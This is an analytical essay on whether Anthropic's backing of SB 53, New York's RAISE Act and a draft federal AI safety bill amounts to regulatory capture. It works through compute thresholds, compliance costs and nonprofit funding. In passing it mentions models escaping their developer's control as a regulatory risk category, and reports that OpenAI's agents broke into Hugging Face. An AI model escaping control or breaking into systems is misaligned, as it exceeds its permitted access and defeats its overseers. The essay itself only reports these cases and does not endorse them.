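A standard approximation lets readers work out which firms cross the compute threshold. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six are for making a prediction and four are for working out how to correct the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

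Suppose firm B trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

Firm C trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

| Firm | Its own training | Annual revenue | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which builds an app on another firm's model | None | Any amount | No duties |
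| B, a lab | 1.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | No duties |
| C, a lab | 1.2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Lighter duties, no state fines |
| D, an established company with the same model as C | 1.2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | All duties, fines up to $1 million per violation |

Firm A is the typical AI startup, and SB 53 places no duties on it. It could grow to $10 billion in revenue and still have none, as long as it never trained a frontier model. Firm B has trained a substantial model but is still far below the threshold. It would have to use more than four times its original compute on later reinforcement learning before SB 53 applied.

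Firms C and D have identical models, which presumably pose identical dangers, but C, the smaller firm, has much lighter obligations. This concession sacrifices some safety. If anything, it gives C an advantage over D, which is the opposite of what an incumbent trying to raise its rivals' costs would want.

### What 10^26 operations cost

How many startups resemble firm C depends mostly on the price of computing. Chips like Nvidia's H100 can each perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If a developer rents them for $2 an hour each and achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

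At $3 an hour, the cost is about $208 million. If newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic halved the cost of each operation, it would be about $70 million. These figures exclude salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, which can add a great deal. New York's legislators seem to have had a similar amount in mind, since their original bill paired 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs.

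On the middle assumption, firm B's model costs $25 million to train and firm C's costs $167 million, which is more than three years of C's revenue. No startup pays for that out of sales, so a firm in C's position must have investors willing to put in hundreds of millions of dollars. Those investors can also afford to pay someone to fill in a transparency report.

The compute threshold will become less protective as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million after four years, and the unchanged threshold would apply to many more labs. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they keep applying to frontier developers and, for the heavier duties, to "well-resourced" ones. The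 legislature doesn't have to follow the department's advice.

### Where Anthropic and New York set the threshold

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which Anthropic published on July 7, 2025, before the dispute, supports Amodei's claim that the company proposed an early version of the exemption. It proposed rules much like SB 53's for the largest developers, with exemptions for smaller ones. As examples of where the threshold might lie, Anthropic gave annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and it asked startups for their views on the figures.

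The timing is good evidence for Anthropic, which published the proposal three months before Sacks's post and two months before lawmakers settled the final text of SB 53. The proposal isn't proof that lawmakers took the idea from Anthropic, and its details are less generous than Amodei's summary suggests. A lab with $200 million in revenue would have faced the full rules under Anthropic's example, but it faces only the lighter duties under SB 53 because the legislature chose a revenue threshold five times as high.

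New York lawmakers tried two approaches to size thresholds. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The signed version had no revenue threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A frontier model was again one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the definition also included smaller models if the developer had spent at least $5 million "distilling" them, or using a frontier model to train them.

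Firm C would probably have faced every duty in that version because its single training run cost an estimated $167 million, even though it earned only $50 million a year. The accusers could fairly have cited the signed RAISE Act as a safety law that treated a well-funded startup like a very large company.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to change it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for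 later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like SB 53, the amended law still imposes some duties on every frontier developer, but civil enforcement applies only to the large ones, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date. So no startup will ever have to comply with the stricter version.

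In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a tougher proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial threshold | Position of firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | No figure given | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Exempt |
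| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Lighter duties |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | 10^26 | $100 million in computing costs | Probably all duties |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Lighter duties |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | Exempt |

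Both of Anthropic's proposals would have exempted firm C, assuming it spends less than $1 billion a year on research. On this point they are more lenient than the laws that passed. This counts against the view that Anthropic designed its proposals to crush small labs, and it fits Amodei's remark in August 2026, reported by Fortune, that the company tries to give smaller competitors an advantage. Labs that raise far more money than C are harder cases.

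### Startups with billions to spend

In an interview with WIRED a month after the June 2026 proposal, Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, defended the company's push for tougher state laws. He called the transparency laws of 2025 "a really important start" but said that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Asked in effect whether tougher rules would hurt startups, he pointed to the revenue threshold and said, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold."

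Maxwell Zeff, who conducted the interview, thought a handful of startups could reach the thresholds soon enough. He named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars and might compete with Anthropic, though their revenue was far below that of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Zeff is right that the word "startup" obscures an important difference. A company can be young, unprofitable and dependent on investors and still be one of the few able to train a dangerous model. If its revenue reaches $500 million, it is no longer small for compliance purposes, though it may still be much smaller than its main competitors. Growth can also be very fast. In his October statement, Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and $7 billion nine months later. A startup growing that fast would move from the lighter duties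 to the full list within about a year.

Fernandez also left out the spending test in Anthropic's own framework. The framework would cover a lab with no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which a startup with billions from investors could do. SB 53 has no such test, so the same lab would have only the lighter duties in California while it had no revenue.

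An accuser could see the spending test as a way to cover rich new rivals that a revenue test misses. It's the part of Anthropic's proposals that best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. There is also an obvious safety reason for it, since a model's danger depends on what it can do, and revenue is a poor measure of that. A secretive lab might build a very capable system before selling anything, and a law based on revenue would barely affect it. Zeff himself thought Anthropic's more defensible argument was that the same rules should apply to any company big enough to build a powerful model, because the risks are the same.

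The spending test applies to every company above the threshold, including Anthropic and its largest competitors. It would be suspicious if it applied only to newcomers or exempted Anthropic. A lab that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford a compliance team, since a $10 million team would equal 1 percent of its research budget. I don't think that's trivial for a company with no revenue, but it would hardly keep out a firm that can afford to train frontier models.

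### Lower thresholds and heavier duties

Critics of SB 53 could accept its current text and still worry about its expansion, because a legislature can extend the reporting requirements and penalties to more companies by changing one number. The bill's findings allow for this, stating that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

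When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September 2025, it called the compute threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Nine months later, it proposed a threshold ten times lower.

On October 17, 2026, Sacks used this number against Anthropic, which had been circulating a draft federal bill. He wrote on X that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier.

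The question was fair, because a training run of that size costs about $14 million at the prices assumed above, and many startups can raise that much. If compute were the only test, Sacks would be right that the bill reached far beyond the frontier. But the June framework covers only developers that also meet the revenue or spending test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft bill "represents the proposals outlined in" that framework. A bill that kept both tests would exempt firm B, which has $50 million in revenue, even though its model is well above 10^25.

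Sacks has a better argument if the emphasis is on "eventually." Once 10^25 operations become cheap, the financial tests will be nearly all that keeps companies out. By then, many established software companies might train their own models and earn $500 million a year from products that use AI. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation, which SB 53 does not, but that won't help if AI becomes a part of most software. These established companies aren't startups, however, and a lawmaker who shared Sacks's worry could raise the compute figure without giving up the rest of the bill.

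Duties can also increase without any change to the thresholds. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis, but the final law left them out. By 2026 Anthropic wanted developers to hire independent evaluators regularly and publish a risk report every six months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic also disagreed with the two companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers bring in evaluators every four months. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so the cost of complying there could rise without another legislative vote.

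Between July 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic raised its suggested revenue threshold from about $100 million to $500 million and proposed much more demanding rules for companies above it. The critics were therefore correct that the first law would lead to more demanding ones, at least in what Anthropic would ask for, but they were less accurate about small companies.

### What compliance might cost

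The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued most persistently that compliance costs hurt startups. Its *Who regulates AI* warns that a patchwork of state laws could "hit startups with burdensome compliance costs" and make it harder for them to keep pace with larger companies. Its *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, increase burdens even on small developers with no ties to those states. The complaint continued after SB 53 took effect. In January 2026, Fortune published Richardson and Tanenblatt's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*.

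Without a reliable estimate of what SB 53 costs, we can't compare words like "burdensome" and "crushing" with a company's revenue, but we can ask how much the law would have to cost to matter. For firm C, 1 percent of revenue is $500,000 a year. Compliance would cost that much only if publishing a page of basic facts about each new model, telling staff about their rights and reporting rare incidents occupied two or three well-paid employees full time. That seems unlikely, although a whistleblower lawsuit could cost as much in a bad year.

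A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has the strongest complaint. One percent of its revenue is $5 million a year, enough to pay for a sizable team to write the framework, carry out the assessments and keep up with the reports. A company with $50 billion in revenue could hire the same team for 0.01 percent. SB 53 doesn't phase in the heavier duties above $500 million, so it gives mid-sized challengers no relief from this disparity.

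Anthropic's own endorsement of SB 53 includes evidence for its critics' case. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow," and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. If so, the law adds little to these companies' costs, while a newcomer has to develop those practices from scratch. Salop and Scheffman warned about this kind of standard. After the bill passed, OpenAI, which hadn't publicly supported it, said it could "live with it," according to The Decoder.

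But a newcomer can train a frontier model, release it and earn its first $500 million before it needs a framework. The theory of raising rivals' costs works only if the prospect of these duties discourages investors years in advance. A cost of 1 percent or less once a company has succeeded is unlikely to do that when the training run alone costs more than $100 million.

Firm A could still pay indirectly. Suppose complying with SB 53 costs firm D $10 million a year, or 0.5 percent of its revenue, and D passes all of it on to customers in proportion to what they spend. A startup that buys $200,000 of access to D's model would pay another $1,000 a year. Competition might keep D from raising its prices even that much, since a larger developer can spread the same cost over more customers.

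Losing access to a model would hurt an app builder far more than a small price increase. SB 53 gives California no power to block a release, but Anthropic's 2026 framework includes options for letting a government agency stop new deployments or restrict existing ones. WIRED reported that after the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive that summer, the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Startups of any size that depended on those models lost access. A size threshold for developers wouldn't protect startups from this risk, which is a better reason for them to worry about the newer proposals than the cost of paperwork.

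None of these costs can explain the damage Sacks described in October 2025. He wrote in the present tense that a "regulatory frenzy" was hurting startups, but SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026 and the RAISE Act was still waiting for Hochul's signature. Sacks may not have had SB 53 in mind, since according to *AI #138 Part 2* he had praised it a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. The harm would then have to come from the many other bills in state legislatures, and Sacks would need to connect Anthropic to those bills to blame it for the harm.

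## Replies about responsibility for state AI bills

To make that connection, Sacks would have to tie Anthropic to more than half of the roughly 1,500 AI-related bills that the R Street Institute counted, or name the few that hurt startups most, but his post didn't name any.

The subjects of the bills matter more than their number, because Anthropic's warnings are mostly about catastrophic risk and many legislators were writing bills about other things. *AI #138 Part 2*, published in the week of Sacks's post, covered three California bills that had just reached Governor Gavin Newsom, none of which concerned catastrophic risk. He signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have procedures against suicide and self-harm content and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, and a bill that would have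 limited automation at ports.

Laws on the most advanced models were still rare a year later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, named three, from California, New York and Illinois. Legislators introduce many more bills than they pass, but they would have had to introduce 150 bills on catastrophic risk to account for a tenth of R Street's total.

Mowshowitz denied that there was a frenzy. He thought the states were responding as they normally do to an important new technology, and that Anthropic would oppose the vast majority of their bills if asked. The claim about Anthropic is his guess, since the company has taken no public position on most of the bills.

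### Who wrote the bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 53 were nonprofits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, also Democrats, wrote the RAISE Act.

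Safety nonprofits are therefore more likely than Anthropic to be responsible for bills on catastrophic risk. *AI #138 Part 2* reproduces an exchange in which Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, that the AI safety movement had lobbied and had been influential, particularly with the Biden administration.

Anthropic's own record on the main measures is mixed:

| Measure | What it would do | What Anthropic did | Outcome |
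|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Make developers of the largest models liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken reasonable care | Sought a weaker bill, won changes, then spoke mildly in its favor without endorsing it | Newsom vetoed it |
| The moratorium, Congress, 2025 | Block state AI laws for ten years | Lobbied against it | The Senate removed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Require safety plans and incident reports | Took no position when it passed the legislature in June | Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to changes |
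| SB 53, California, 2025 | Require transparency about safety | Endorsed it in September | Newsom signed it |

Wiener also wrote SB 1047, the most ambitious of the state bills. Anthropic asked him to weaken it, which a company trying to set off a wave of state regulation would hardly have done. Clark also criticized the RAISE Act in June 2025, writing on X that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. But Stigler's theory predicts that firms will shape a bill to suit themselves, and a company can do that without having started it. So although the record on SB 1047 is good evidence that Anthropic did not cause the bill, it gives no reason to think the company lacked influence over the text.

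Anthropic's influence on SB 53 is harder to measure. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based the transparency duties in SB 53 on their June 2025 report. He added those duties in the same week of July that Anthropic published its own transparency proposal, so neither text is obviously the source of the other. Anthropic has since named one of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its chief global affairs officer. An accuser could cite that as evidence of influence, although the appointment came after the law had passed.

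Amodei later claimed more credit for Anthropic than its defenders had given it. In 2025 Mowshowitz had written that the company "had nothing to do with the origin of these bills." In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X, "We played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)," and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the post.

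Both accounts can be true, since a company can play a key role in a bill that somebody else began. Amodei also had reason to play down Anthropic's part in 2025, when he was answering an official who thought the company had done too much to promote regulation. A year later he had reason to play it up, because he was answering Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who thought it had done too little. Even by his later account, Anthropic played a large part in only a few laws, which is far from principal responsibility for a national wave of them.

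Sacks might have made a stronger case by complaining about which bills succeed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding ones had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. There are two possible explanations, and in neither did the industry cause a frenzy. Companies could have steered legislators towards rules they already followed, which Carpenter and Moss might call weak capture, or legislators could equally have passed what they could get a governor to sign.

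### The moratorium and the wait for Congress

Anthropic's main reply was that it had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. Amodei wrote that the company backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He opposed the moratorium because it would have "blocked any action without offering a federal alternative." Clark likewise told Sacks that transparency was "best handled federally" and that SB 53 would produce evidence for later federal rules.

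Amodei had taken this position before the quarrel. On June 5, 2025, while the moratorium was still in the budget bill, he published a guest essay in the New York Times. In it, he asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for a decade, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. One company's lobbying can't explain that margin in a Republican-majority Senate, especially when the White House disliked the company. It is less clear how much of the industry agreed with Anthropic. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported that Anthropic had joined many other AI companies in opposing the moratorium, but in his statement Amodei mentioned only "many other organizations," which may not have been companies.

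Amodei's position is coherent, but it carried little risk for Anthropic in 2025. When Congress is nowhere near passing a federal law, a company can safely ask for one, then support state bills while telling critics that it would rather not. A test of Amodei's stated preference would require Anthropic to draft a federal law.

Mowshowitz reported that Sacks had praised SB 53 as a possible national model. The report is weak evidence on its own, because Mowshowitz did not quote Sacks and was angry at him when he wrote it. Even if Sacks did praise the bill, that would not make him a hypocrite, because someone can support a rule for the whole country and still worry about states passing fifty versions of it.

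### Fifty sets of rules

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks and others, made a better argument from that dread than Sacks did in his post. He argued that only rich companies can comply with fifty sets of rules, even if each rule is light. His argument doesn't depend on anyone having a bad motive.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the state laws differ. Suppose the first state's law costs a covered developer $5 million a year, and the other forty-nine states then pass their own laws. A developer that can reuse its first safety plan and tests will pay much less for each new state than one that has to start again.

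| Cost of each additional state | Total for fifty states | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (nearly identical laws) | $9.9 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| $500,000 (some separate work) | $29.5 million | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| $5 million (nothing reusable) | $250 million | 50% | 0.5% |

In late 2026, the situation was much closer to the mildest case than to the worst. Only a few states had laws on frontier models, and New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's. In the worst case, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a giant company would barely be affected. That would be a serious barrier to challengers, which no legislator would have intended.

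Palihapitiya's objection does not apply to a startup that is below the size threshold in all fifty states, because it would have no duties under any of these bills. The exemption works only if every state includes a threshold, since a state without one can impose its rules on any developer that does business there. The RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it would probably have applied in full to a lab with only $50 million in revenue.

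The thresholds in frontier laws also don't exempt small companies from bills on other subjects. A company with four employees that never trains a model may still have to follow SB 243 if its product is a companion chatbot. If all fifty states had similar laws, plus rules on hiring or medical advice, a startup might need a lawyer while it was still very small. This is the strongest part of Palihapitiya's argument, but it is also the part least related to Anthropic, which had no visible role in most of those bills.

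His argument supports a single federal law, which Amodei said he wanted. The two sides disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. The moratorium would have left the country with almost no AI-specific rules in the meantime, and Anthropic preferred to let the states go ahead. A company that wanted to use a patchwork of state laws to wear down smaller rivals would not have offered to replace it.

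### The federal bill Anthropic drafted

In 2026 Anthropic turned its June framework into a draft bill and showed it to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the bill's confidential text on October 16. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the June framework to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime.

The 37-page draft was unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, pointed out that the findings section was empty and the penalty amounts were in brackets or blank. Rijo also noted that Anthropic's name appeared nowhere and treated the authorship as unverified, but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, publicly acknowledged the draft.

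Under the draft, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and let outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. The Department of Commerce would regulate them. According to Bot Mutiny, the developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

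Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and the court could suspend it for an initial 45 days. The court could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

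In return, states could no longer make their own rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would override. States could keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 thirteen months earlier, but Clark and Amodei had said they wanted a federal law to replace it.

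The draft also supports Sacks's complaint about its reach more than the June framework did. According to Rijo, the draft's definitions count anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations as a "frontier developer." That would include firm B, the hypothetical lab with $50 million in revenue. But the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, so firm B would presumably have fewer duties than a large company.

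### Why supporters of regulation objected

People who had defended Anthropic against Sacks were among the draft's harshest critics. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which advocates of regulation also had reservations about. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the June draft's three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the ban.

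Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and did not let Commerce set those standards or define a safe model. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

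The court procedure drew even more anger. A judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Because the draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, he concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so Calvin was not neutral, but his objection rests on the draft's wording.

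Mowshowitz wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, reversing the draft's order. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that those hazards are ordinary in scale, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. It added that even under workplace safety law, an official can obtain a temporary restraining order without notice. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, and Hashim praised its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But Mowshowitz was not sure the draft was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove.

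In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Brian Merchant (2026), a critic of the technology industry, objected that Anthropic was trying to write its own laws.

Sacks complained that the draft would cover too many companies in the same week that safety advocates complained it would restrain the leading ones too little. If both were right, the result would look much like capture, because smaller developers would come under the law while the largest would get weak audits and protection from the states. But every developer, including Anthropic's rivals, would get the same protection in court, and the revenue test would still spare small companies much of the work. Hashim's simpler explanation is that Anthropic had become a target of the executive branch and wanted to protect itself, which is self-interested and perhaps bad for safety, but isn't a way of raising rivals'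 costs.

Cimino defended the draft's aim but conceded some points about its details. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only with "a very strong federal standard," and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He pointed out that federal law already displaces state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. He also gave a political reason for including preemption: some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere.

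Cimino agreed that the bar for halting models must not be so high that the government never uses the power, but he wanted a court to guard against abuse. He wrote that the damage and casualty figures came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough," according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

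Anthropic had said it would like a federal law to replace state rules, and it acted on that preference by drafting one. The draft was weak evidence for the claim that Anthropic would give up state laws only for something stronger. Cimino promised a rewrite that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. That would satisfy some of the safety advocates but leave developers with more state rules to follow, which was Palihapitiya's original complaint.

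## Replies about philanthropic money and the accusers' own interests

Nonprofits did more than Anthropic to start the state bills on catastrophic risk, so it matters who funds the nonprofits. In November 2025, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, summarized him as blaming a $1 billion plot by billionaires in effective altruism. Sacks himself called the funding "propaganda money."

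His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She considers Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest funder.

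### What the billion dollars covers

In a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt started with two totals that other people had compiled for funding of work on existential risk from AI, $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. She added that sum to each, which gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and rounded the results to "over $1 billion."

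FLI's money came almost entirely from a single cryptocurrency gift from Buterin in 2021. That money accounts for 57 percent of her lower total and 43 percent of the higher one. Money that a nonprofit receives is different from money spent on changing minds, and FLI works on nuclear weapons as well as AI. One FLI program does pay people to make online content about AI safety. Its planned budget was $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). That comes to $1.2 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Buterin's gift.

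Weiss-Blatt gave no start date for her totals, but they probably cover most of a decade, since Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Spread over ten years, $1.1 billion is $110 million a year. Bankman-Fried's giving ended when FTX collapsed, three years before Sacks's post, so it can have paid for very little of the publicity Sacks complained about.

Her map lists hundreds of organizations, including university labs and blogs as well as lobbying groups. A lab that tests whether a model can write malicious code counts as one entry, the same as a group that spends its whole budget on lobbyists. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much political pressure these organizations exert, though it gives a fair idea of how many people in research and policy take the danger seriously.

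### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The funder's own figures are more useful than the map. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people to work on a problem) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Even if Sacks's figure was loose in 2025, one funder was on course by late 2026 to match it within a year.

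AI has also become a much larger part of what Coefficient does. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, estimates that $336 million of the funder's first $2.8 billion, or 12 percent, had gone to AI safety by the end of 2024. That is probably too low, since Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone is half that amount, though the two may define AI safety differently. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, about a third of it through its AI portfolio.

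The individual grants in the table below show what the money buys. Open Philanthropy published the Stanford grant on its own site. Longterm Wiki (2026) records the grant to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records the grant to that think tank. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports the grant to Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit.

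| Recipient | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36 million | A nonprofit that OpenAI later brought in to investigate its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million over three years | A larger technical research team |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General costs of a think tank that works on AI standards and the governance of computing power |
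| Stanford University | $2.9 million | A test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks |
| Princeton University | $0.9 million | A test of how well AI can do AI research |

Four of the five grants are for research, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the funding goes to research. Coefficient's yearly totals don't show this either, because they cover technical work and fieldbuilding and may leave out grants to policy think tanks. The same work can also serve as both research and advocacy, as when Stanford publishes a test showing that a model can break into computers and a witness cites it at a hearing.

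POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had asked to investigate AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told POLITICO that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. One critic called the money for such posts "overwhelmingly lopsided." This is the best evidence for the accusers in the funding record, because a staff member who drafts questions for a senator has far more influence over a bill than blogs do. But it is evidence of a philanthropist's influence, and an accuser would still have to connect it to a company's interests before calling it regulatory capture.

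The accusers' totals kept growing in 2026. A New York Post column by Lydia Moynihan, excerpted on bubbles.town, cited a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report said a donor network centered on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient's AI grants come to only about $1.7 billion of that, counting the outside estimate up to 2024, the 2025 figure and everything it expected to commit in 2026. The rest would have to come from other donors or include money for other causes, such as global health.

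### What donors may keep secret

Sacks's complaint that the money is hidden depends on American disclosure rules, which differ by type of organization:

| Type of organization | What the public can see | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity, known as a 501(c)(3) | A yearly tax return with its income, top salaries, lobbying costs and larger grants to US organizations | Its donors' names, which it reports only to the tax authorities |
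| Private foundation | The same kind of return, with its large donors and all its grants | Very little |
| Social welfare group, known as a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit | A yearly tax return | Its donors' names, which since 2020 it has not had to give even to the tax authorities |
| Super PAC, which can spend without limit on elections | Every donor of more than $200 | Nothing directly, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that conceals its own donors |

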